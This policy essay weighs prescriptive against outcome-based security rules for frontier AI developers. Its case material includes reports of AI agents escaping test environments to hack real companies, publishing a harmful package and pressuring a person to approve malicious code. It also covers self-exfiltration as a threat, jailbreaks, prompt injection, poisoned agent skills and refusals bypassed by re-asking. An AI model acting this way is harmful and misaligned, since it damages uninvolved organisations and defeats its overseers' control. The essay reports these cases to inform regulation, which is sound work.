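# Prescriptive rules for the largest AI firms or outcome-based regulation: the trade-offs for AI security

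## What are prescriptive and outcome-based regulation, and what makes an AI system security-relevant?

Prescriptive and outcome-based regulation are two ways of writing a safety or security duty into law. A prescriptive rule specifies the safeguard, such as a fence of a given height or a particular encryption method. An outcome-based rule, also called performance-based, specifies the result, such as a site that intruders cannot enter, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Lawmakers have long used both in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and finance. They now face the same choice for artificial intelligence, particularly for the few companies whose systems could do serious damage if someone stole, misused or tampered with them, or if the systems acted harmfully on their own.

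A third form, the management-based rule, sits between these two and is often mistaken for one of them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes the forms by whether they apply to an organisation's planning, its actions or its results, some of which affect the public. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls technology-based, apply to actions, such as the equipment a firm uses or the steps its staff follow. Performance-based rules apply to results. Management-based rules apply to planning and require a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it.

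Their example is American meat plants, where government inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a requirement that each plant write a plan. The plant must chart its process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and write down how it will check the limit and what it will do when a reading goes over. The regulations do not dictate the limits, and the plan does not need advance approval. But a plant still breaks the law if its plan falls short of the government's requirements or if it ships contaminated food.

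*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compares US security regimes in industries from electricity to health care and sorts their requirements into four types: prescriptive, outcome-based, risk-informed and hybrid. Risk-informed requirements vary with the threats each organisation faces, so a more exposed firm must do more. The study has no separate category for management-based rules. But firms under the outcome-based and risk-informed regimes typically had to assess their own weaknesses and write security plans for a regulator or outside assessor to review, which amounts to management-based regulation.

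### Rules, standards and principles

Lawyers have an older pair of terms for a related distinction, "rules" and "standards". A rule settles what is allowed before anyone acts, while a standard leaves part of that question for a regulator or court to settle afterwards. (Engineers use "standard" to mean almost the opposite, a detailed technical specification.) Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, prefer the terms "rules" and "principles". In their driving example, a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. They note that principle-based regulation is also called outcome-based, performance-based and management-based regulation, and that some scholars treat all of these as roughly the same thing.

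Rules and principles differ in precision, while prescriptive and outcome-based rules differ in whether they fix the means or the end. An outcome-based rule can therefore be very precise. For example, a car's brakes must pass a set performance test, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, see no reason to exempt AI-assisted brakes. General-purpose AI is harder to test this way because its uses vary so much. For that reason, they group fixed means and fixed ends together as "guardrails" and argue for management-based rules instead. To write either a precise outcome or a specific safeguard into law, a regulator has to know which one is right.

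### One duty written in each form

The difference is easiest to see in the duty to prevent theft of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (the structure it had before training) and some computing power to run the stolen weights. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. The developer's monitoring and restrictions do not carry over to the stolen copy.

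| | Prescriptive | Outcome-based | Management-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample wording | Keep a central inventory of models, and let only authorised users reach the network that stores the weights | Protect the weights so that a criminal gang or an insider cannot take them | Assess who might steal the weights and how; write a security plan, follow it and revise it |
| What the firm must do | Install both controls, whatever else it does | Reach that level of protection by any means it chooses | Carry out the analysis, choose its own controls, keep records and correct failures |
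| What an inspector checks | The inventory against the servers, and the access list against the staff list | Whether skilled testers, attacking as a gang or an insider would, can get the weights out | Whether the plan has the required parts and staff follow it; under a stricter law, whether it is good enough |
| What counts as a breach | A missing entry or an unauthorised account, even if nobody steals anything | A successful test attack, or a real theft by an attacker of the stated kind | A missing, incomplete or ignored plan; under a stricter law, a weak one |

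The prescriptive wording adapts two entries from a RAND list of security controls. The outcome-based wording draws on a scale of five security levels that RAND devised in 2024. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a firm that is a priority target of a state. A law that simply forbade the loss of the weights would be a poor rule, because the breach would be discovered only after the theft, if at all, and nobody can recall a leaked model. A target level of protection lets an inspector act earlier, although testing for level 5 requires testers with skills close to a state's.

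Suppose a gang steals the weights by a route nobody had thought of. A firm with both prescribed controls in place has broken no prescriptive rule, but it has breached the outcome-based rule, however hard it tried to prevent the theft. Whether it has breached the management-based rule depends on whether staff followed the plan and, if the law allows the question, whether a competent firm would have foreseen the route. If a firm instead leaves one model off its inventory and no harm follows, it has broken the prescriptive rule but not the outcome-based one.

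Real regimes mix prescriptive and outcome-based rules. The payment-card industry's security standard sets detailed technical controls, but a business may substitute its own if it can show that they achieve the same objective, Mitch and colleagues report. The US regime for chemical plants, whose legal authority lapsed in 2023, set 18 security outcomes and required each plant to write a plan for reaching them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, sets a loosely worded outcome: signatories must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity". What counts as appropriate depends on a "Security Goal", but the protections must cover listed dangers such as insider threats, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Signatories also accept that they will often have to match at least the state of the art. A developer doesn't have to follow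 the Code and may show compliance with EU law in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Lawmakers therefore need to decide how precise to be for each requirement, rather than for a whole law. Schuett and colleagues would make reporting duties quite specific, because the information governments need is fairly clear. They would keep requirements to test models for dangerous abilities abstract, because testing methods are immature. They put the protection of model weights somewhere in the middle, because attacks specific to AI are poorly understood but national security agencies know a great deal about guarding secrets.

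### Four ways in which AI becomes security-relevant

An AI system is security-relevant when its theft, misuse or compromise, or its own actions, could harm many people or essential systems. A safeguard against one of these dangers may do nothing about another.

**Theft** covers algorithmic secrets as well as weights, and the secrets may be harder to protect. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a firm has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them out, and it can let most staff use the model without letting them copy it. The architecture contains far less information. RAND pointed out that an engineer can leave with it memorized, and that many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. The network controls in the table would not prevent this kind of theft.

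In **misuse**, the attacker is a user who asks the model for help in hacking a network or making a pathogen, without having to break in or take the model from its developer. Mitch and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its newest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. Developers defend against misuse with refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. These defences all depend on the developer still controlling the model, so theft makes misuse worse.

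**Compromise** means that an attacker tampers with a system on which other people rely. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that altering a model's weights can degrade it or prepare a targeted attack. An attacker can also tamper with an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, without touching the model, by using add-ons called skills. In February 2026, the security firm Koi.ai examined ClawHub, an open-source marketplace for skills, and found that 824 of about 10,700 were harmful or unauthorised, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). These skills opened a hidden way into everything the agent could reach. When many organisations run the same agent, one bad component can harm them all, which is called systemic exposure.

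**Harmful action by the system itself** needs no human attacker. The blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration* gives the example of an AI that copies itself out of its developer's computers and spreads. Conventional security aims to stop outsiders and disloyal employees, but an AI agent working on a company's own servers may already have the permissions an intruder would have to steal. Definitions often omit this danger. Mitch and colleagues, for instance, define frontier developers as those building systems at or above the level of the most advanced models, which pose elevated risks "if misused, stolen, or compromised".

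### Three meanings of "dominant"

That definition also identifies firms by capability, which is only one of the things people mean by "dominant" when they call for stricter rules on dominant AI firms. Competition lawyers would think first of market share. Someone worried about security breaches would consider how many organisations would be harmed if a firm's systems failed.

These tests can identify different companies. A laboratory might train the most capable model in the world and keep it for its own researchers. The model would have no market share, but its weights would be the ones most worth stealing. The company with the most popular chatbot might have a weaker model, and its users could quickly switch to a rival. Another company might sell a modest model that hospitals, banks and water utilities have built into their software and cannot quickly replace. A marketplace such as ClawHub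 can put its users at risk without training any model. A law that selects firms by capability would cover the laboratory but not the hospitals' supplier, and one that selects them by market share could leave out both.

### The form of the rule and the firms it covers

Deciding whom to cover is separate from deciding how to write the rule, though people debating regulation often merge the two. The old chemical regime covered a plant only if it held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals, and the form of the plant's duties was a separate question. Four of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied show that any combination of the two choices is possible. The AI versions in the table are hypothetical.

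| | Prescriptive rule | Outcome-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected firms** | US rules on classified information: contractors with access to secrets must follow detailed procedures. *For AI:* only frontier developers must keep an inventory of models | US chemical plant security, until 2023: high-risk sites had to meet 18 security outcomes. *For AI:* only frontier developers must be able to keep out a criminal gang |
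| **All firms in the field** | Payment-card security: merchants, banks and processors must apply detailed controls. *For AI:* every developer must keep an inventory of models | US health-data security: more than a million providers, insurers and related bodies must protect records, largely by means they choose. *For AI:* every developer must be able to keep out a criminal gang |

The health-data regime fits its cell least neatly, since it contains some prescriptive rules and relies heavily on each provider's own risk assessment.

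Keeping these choices separate helps answer some familiar objections. Mitch and colleagues warn that stringent security requirements could favour rich companies and keep small ones out of the market. That is a reason to exempt small companies, which a legislature can do without loosening the rules for anyone else. The exemption wouldn't address their other warning, that such requirements could slow even well-resourced developers and help competitors in China. Flexible rules can also be hard on small firms. Small health-care providers, for example, struggled with the required risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. A law that covered only companies able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model would largely avoid this problem.

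## Why apply stricter rules to a few AI firms?

Holding a few AI firms to stricter duties than other large businesses needs more justification than an exemption for small companies provides. The usual case combines four claims. It holds that a few firms have the most dangerous capabilities; that many organisations depend on them, so one flaw can do damage in many places at once; that outsiders bear most of that damage, which leaves the firms with too little reason to prevent it; and that these firms can best afford the safeguards. Some of these claims are better supported than others, and they do not all apply to the same companies.

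### A small group with the most capable models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms at the frontier. Few others can join them, because the systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. A regulator could get to know each of these firms, but not the many thousands of companies that use their models.

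The group's newest models can also do things that slightly older ones cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range imitating a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This range imitates a corporate network with stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network had also gone through a security design review.

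OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

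The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A September test by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for the leading laboratories, had been less alarming. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two testers used different targets, so their results need not conflict. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how many firms have reached this level. Still, successes ranged from none to 23 among OpenAI's models alone, which suggests that the most dangerous hacking abilities appear first in the most advanced models.

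OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". After early tests of Astra, it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for that model.

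### One flaw, many victims

A firm can also be dangerous because of who relies on it. If 100 hospitals each have their own software supplier, and each supplier has an independent 1 percent chance of a disabling failure in any year, one hospital goes down each year on average, and its patients go to the next one. If all 100 share a supplier with the same 1 percent chance of failure, the average is still one hospital a year, but all 100 go down together about once a century, and their patients have nowhere to go. With separate suppliers, the chance of all 100 failing in the same year is practically zero. The shared supplier is just as reliable as the separate ones, but its failure does more harm because it hits every hospital at once.

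Dan Geer and six other security specialists made this argument about Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it against almost any of them. They added that Microsoft tied its products tightly together, which made the software more complex and made it harder for customers to leave. They suggested, among other remedies, that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. A trade group that included rivals of Microsoft published the paper, which is a reason to be wary of its remedies but does not change the fact that one flaw could expose nearly all desktop computers.

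The failure that best fits their warning came from another company, the security firm CrowdStrike, and no attacker caused it. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

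Ball and Ramakrishnan apply the same reasoning to an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. An attacker might find a prompt that bypasses the model's restrictions, hide instructions in web pages that AI agents read, or plant text in the training data that makes the model malfunction later. Any of these could make many systems fail at once, even if the model itself has no catastrophic abilities.

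Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the figures are a year old. They support the claim that a few suppliers serve most of the market, but customers do move between those suppliers. Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 50 percent for OpenAI and 12 percent for Anthropic. Customers who can switch over two years are less locked in than Windows users were, but this helps little during an outage unless a business has already connected its software to a second supplier and tested it.

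A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a bad version for everyone at once, without the machine-by-machine repairs that CrowdStrike's software needed. But it cannot undo what AI agents did in the meantime, such as deleting records or sending money.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent an expected loss of $20 million. If $18 million of that loss would fall on others, the developer would spend $5 million to avoid only $2 million of its own losses. It has a financial reason to skip the safeguard, even though society as a whole would be $15 million better off with it. CrowdStrike's standard contract limited most customers' claims to roughly the fees they had paid, and the airline passengers stranded by its 2024 outage had no contract with the company.

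A developer has a stronger motive to protect its model weights, but its own loss is limited to what the weights and its reputation are worth, while a thief who used them to attack hospitals or power grids could cause a much larger loss. Mitch and colleagues add that competition discourages investment in security, because a laboratory that expects its rivals to skimp may fall behind if it slows down. They also give the opposing argument that leading laboratories already want to protect their intellectual property, have the money and experts to do so, and in several cases have published security commitments. But those commitments are not legally binding, and they differ over which abilities should trigger stronger protection and what that protection should be.

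Events in 2026 showed how AI firms' tests can harm outsiders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests' instructions told the model to break into a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, its partner for these tests.

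In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package was up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company unconnected to the test. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it judged that the models had also behaved badly, by disregarding evidence that the targets were real and acting recklessly to complete the task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

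Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had allowed one of its models to reach the internet, where the model exploited a weakness in another company's service (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In September, Google also acknowledged that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Google said that the model stopped in each case when it recognised that the company was real (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

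Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem several of its customers shared to one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real web domain, and some models targeted that domain. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among so much simulated hacking.

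The victims had not chosen these developers as suppliers, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing better ones, which supports the claim about outsiders. The evidence that the firms had underinvested is weaker. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped, and neither precaution sounds beyond its means. But AISI had an incident of its own. Ortutay reported that agents in its tests carried out harmful activity against real people and organisations, and that one invented online identities to pressure a person to approve malicious code. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, as was its normal practice. It has no product to sell and no rivals to beat, so commercial pressure cannot explain its mistake. Much of what happened is more likely explained by testers not yet having adjusted to what the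 models could do, and a legal duty might help with that as well.

### Who can afford the safeguards

Much of the cost of security is about the same for small firms as for large ones. If a security team, outside audits and record-keeping cost $20 million a year, they would take up 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that the government has few people with the technical knowledge to supervise AI developers and would waste their time on a long list of small firms.

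The developer is also often the only one who can fix the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's users will generally have little ability to detect dangerous properties that arose in training. A thousand hospitals could each pay an expert to examine the same model from the outside and still learn less than its developer already knows. This seems a better reason than wealth for placing the duty on the developer, since a rich company that endangered nobody would not need special rules.

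### Risks that belong to the firm as a whole

So far the dangers have mostly come from particular models, so a law could regulate those models rather than the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such a law would miss some of the worst risks. A company might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures. Testing every model would not reveal these problems, because none of them is a property of a model.

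Internal use is another example. A developer might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets without releasing it. The danger depends partly on the model and partly on the staff, software and money around it. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's most capable agent lacks certain unpublished data on biological weapons that a much weaker model has. Tests of each model alone might find little to worry about, because the danger depends on whether the company keeps the two apart.

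Failures can also pass from one model to the next. If a developer uses a model with a hidden fault to train its successors, or to watch for intruders and disloyal staff, the fault affects both the company's future models and its means of finding faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, what a drug manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous.

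One of the incidents at Anthropic involved an internal research model, and another involved an early version of a model still in development. A law that applied only once a company released a product would have covered neither. The error was in the test environment, and four different Claude models got out through the same kind of gap. A rule about the company's testing practices, including how it supervises contractors, would have addressed the cause more directly than a rule about any one model.

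Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what form the firm's duties should take. Their examples range from light duties, such as disclosing safety tests and high-stakes internal uses, to operating licences and constant inspections like those nuclear plants face.

### Is size a good measure of danger?

Irregular is far smaller than the laboratories it serves, yet its mistake affected several of them. CrowdStrike's update reached less than 1% of Windows computers. A law that applied only to the companies with the highest revenue or the most users could easily have excluded both companies.

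The objection holds against market share as a general test, but not against a measure chosen to fit the harm, such as capability or the number of organisations that depend on the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base stricter rules on a firm's annual spending on AI research, partly because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They point out that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model, did better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. It would probably have escaped a law covering only large models, but not one covering large developers.

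A law can also reach small suppliers through their customers. After the incidents, Anthropic set requirements for outside partners to meet before testing its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. A regulator could require every covered developer to do the same. This would not reach an independent company that builds something dangerous on a small budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also excludes single-purpose systems, so a government worried about, say, a cheap specialised tool for designing viruses would need another law.

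### Are large suppliers better defended?

Relying on one big company may be the safest choice. A hospital that switched from a leading developer's model to one on its own servers would have to secure those servers itself, probably with a few staff who have other jobs. Large suppliers can hire specialists, watch for attacks across all their customers and fix a flaw for everyone at once. Microsoft did much of this in the years after Geer's paper, and automatic updates now protect computers whose owners would never have installed them themselves.

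If the shared supplier in the 100-hospital example is five times as reliable as the small ones, it has a 0.2 percent chance of failing each year. The average falls from one failed hospital a year to one every five years, so the objection is right about the average. But all 100 hospitals would still fail together in one year out of 500, which would practically never happen with independent suppliers. A big supplier is also a more rewarding target, because one successful attack can give access to many customers. CrowdStrike, itself a security company, caused the outage through the automatic updates that are supposed to keep its customers safe.

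Whether a large supplier is worth the risk depends on how much worse a simultaneous failure is than the same number of separate ones. For a spelling checker, the large supplier is the obvious choice. For hospitals or payment systems, it may be better to keep the large supplier but demand more of it, such as releasing updates to a few customers first, and to have the hospitals keep a way of working without it. This remedy is milder than the limit Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems and preserves the benefits of scale. Strong security teams should also find the duties easier to meet.

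### Do strict rules protect incumbents?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for frontier laboratories in November 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposals "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. An established company can do this by supporting rules that it can afford to follow but newcomers cannot, or by helping to write requirements that describe what it already does.

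Research on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives some support to the worry about cost. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half.

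The GDPR applies to small businesses as well as large ones, so these results count against broad coverage more than against strict rules for a few large firms. Exempting small firms avoids that problem, but a growing company about to lose its exemption faces a sudden increase in costs, and may stop growing or sell itself to a larger competitor. Laws for frontier AI are too recent to show how often this would happen, but so few companies are near the frontier that losing even one challenger would matter.

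Limiting the rules to a few firms does less to stop those firms from influencing what the rules say. The leading developers know more about their systems than anyone in government, so officials will want their advice, and companies that cannot escape a rule have an incentive to weaken it. The best protection is for the government to have its own experts. AISI, for instance, could check OpenAI's models on a network that AISI had designed. A regulator without that ability would have to rely largely on developers to tell it what is dangerous and which safeguards work.

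Sacks's accusation is most serious when a proposal would require newcomers to obtain a costly licence. It is weaker when the rule would impose costs only on the companies asking for it. Those companies' motives still deserve suspicion, but lawmakers can check the text for the usual signs of self-interest: which companies it covers, what it costs them, and whether it requires anything they were not already doing.

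### Will the danger move elsewhere?

A law that applies to only a few firms leaves out everyone else, and the most obvious gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. As with stolen weights, the developer cannot monitor the users or recall the copies. In mid-2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Safeguards did little to slow the testers, who got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

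The open models were also cheap. One full attempt at a simulated corporate attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs are not directly comparable because the three did not get equally far. AISI also warned that it cannot predict from these results whether open models will match the larger jump that closed models made in April 2026.

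The US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to reports from private security companies. But the abilities in those reports already existed in older commercial, open-source and Chinese models, according to CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, doubted that the controls were worth the trouble they caused for law-abiding defenders. "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years on this," he told CyberScoop. Strict rules could even shorten the covered firms' lead if they slowed only those firms.

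A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. AISI describes the gap as time for organisations to use the best closed models to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

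Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the leading firms will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They favour heavy spending on making essential services harder to attack. They would still keep special rules for the leading developers, because the newest dangers will continue to appear at those firms first.

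The objection matters more for some duties than for others. A rule that keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals loses most of its value once a free model offers the same abilities, so limits on access need constant review. The theft of weights also becomes less serious as open models catch up, because the thief gains a lead of only a few months. But duties to run systems securely keep their value when abilities spread. Even when a free Chinese model is available, a hospital is still exposed to a flaw at its American supplier, and an AI agent can still escape a careless test in California.

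## When are prescriptive rules the better choice?

Some AI security duties remain useful as dangerous abilities spread, but legislatures must still decide how much detail to prescribe. A prescriptive rule makes most sense when experts agree that a safeguard works and the same one suits every firm the law covers. It also helps if an inspector can check the safeguard more easily than its intended result. A few AI safeguards already meet these conditions, but many of the more ambitious ones do not.

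### What a fixed requirement makes easier

Suppose a prescriptive rule allows only authorised users to access the network that stores a model's weights. An inspector who finds an unauthorised account can order the firm to close it before anyone uses it to steal the weights. If the law instead imposed only a general duty to keep thieves out, the inspector would have to wait for a theft or pay skilled testers to attempt one.

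Prescriptive rules also help the firm, because its head of security can read the requirement, estimate its cost and tell the board what the law demands. Under a duty to provide "adequate" protection, that person has to guess how a regulator will judge the firm after a breach, when every missed precaution looks obvious. Mitch and colleagues describe prescriptive security standards as deliberately rigid, so that firms interpret the same duty in the same way. In the industries they studied, regulators tended to use such standards where a failure would be very damaging or where firms worked in similar enough conditions to follow uniform practices. Frontier developers fit both descriptions fairly well, since they guard the same kind of asset in the same kind of data centre.

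An official can learn to compare an access list with a staff list in a few weeks, but judging whether a laboratory's defences would stop a criminal gang takes a specialist, whom the laboratory might hire away. Regulators do run short of staff. The number of investigators in the US health-data regime fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose, and at one point there were just 60. An AI regulator overseeing fewer than a dozen firms would not face that many cases, but it would still have to find the specialists.

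Fixed requirements also limit how far firms can get ahead by cutting safeguards, because a safeguard that slows every frontier developer equally puts none of them behind. Mitch and colleagues make this argument but add that firms must trust the regulator to hold their peers to the same standard. That trust comes more easily when the safeguard is something outsiders can count. The protection is limited, though, because firms can still compete by skimping on anything the rule leaves out, and developers in other countries may not have to follow it.

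The last argument for prescriptive rules is that they limit officials' discretion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards for frontier developers. According to its report *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration has been regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Without specific criteria, a company has little basis for disputing an official's claim that its safeguards are inadequate, and an official who dislikes the company can easily use that claim as a pretext. If a rule requires a particular control, the company can simply show that the control is in place. Officials can still choose whom to inspect and how hard to punish, and a legislature can write a rule that it knows only one firm will fail.

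All this rests mostly on reasoning, because there is little evidence on results. Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach gives the best security, because they found too little public data on how well firms under each regime had protected themselves.

### Promises that a firm can rewrite

A company can commit to specific safeguards without any law, and the leading developers have published frameworks that do so. But according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" such promises within the past two years. The paper names no cases to support this accusation, and ARI is not a neutral party, since it makes the accusation as part of its argument for a federal law.

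This charge remains an allegation until someone documents specific cases. That would mean comparing successive versions of each company's framework to see whether a danger threshold had risen or a promised safeguard had disappeared, and checking whether the company released any model before the promised safeguards were ready. An amendment by itself proves little, because a developer may drop a test after finding a better one, or narrow a promise that nobody could have kept.

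ARI's phrase also covers two kinds of conduct. A company can walk back a commitment by changing the text, which a law of any form prevents because the company cannot amend it. A company can also work around a commitment by keeping the text and reading it loosely, and only a precise law does much to prevent that. If a framework promises "strong access controls", the company can decide that its existing controls are strong. It has much less room to do this if the text requires two named people to approve any copying of the weights.

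Voluntary commitments are weak because a company that can revise its own promises has a reason to do so whenever a rival gets ahead. This is true whether or not ARI is right about the past.

### When a rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed the choice between the two in terms of when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance when they write a rule. With a standard, everyone who has to obey it works this out for themselves, and a court or regulator does so again when judging what they did. A standard therefore takes less work to write than a rule but more work to use.

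This gives a simple test. A rule becomes cheaper once the number of times people apply it exceeds

(extra cost of writing the rule) ÷ (saving each time someone applies it).

As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule on model security costs $30 million to develop, while a general standard costs $6 million. Applying the rule to one model costs the firm and the regulator $0.1 million between them. Applying the standard costs them $0.7 million, because both need experts to argue about what is adequate. The rule costs $24 million more to develop and saves $0.6 million each time it is applied, so it breaks even after 40 applications. If five firms each produce four models a year, that takes two years, so the rule saves money overall only if it stays useful for longer than that.

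| Years in use | Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $32 million | $20 million |
| 2 | 40 | $34 million | $34 million |
| 3 | 60 | $36 million | $48 million |

If the technology makes the rule obsolete after one year, the standard is $12 million cheaper. The regulator could instead update the rule every year after the first. Since the rule saves $12 million a year in use, it can become cheaper than the standard overall only if each update costs less than that. With updates at $4 million each, the rule becomes cheaper in its third year. At $10 million each, the total costs are not equal until the end of the seventh year.

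Regulators can also cut the cost of writing a rule by adapting an existing standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven baseline, such as one from the US standards agency NIST, and adding what AI needs. If this cut the cost from $30 million to $12 million, the rule would break even after ten applications, or six months. This approach has limits, however. The foundation warns that monitoring methods that work on ordinary office networks may be unable to keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

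Kaplow's reasoning favours rules most where the same question comes up constantly, as it does for drivers and speed limits. This can happen even under a law for five firms, because their engineers log in to sensitive systems all day. A rule about logins would therefore soon justify the effort of writing it. But a firm decides whether to release a new frontier model only a few times a year, so a rule that tried to settle in advance which models are safe to release might be obsolete before it had been used enough to justify that effort.

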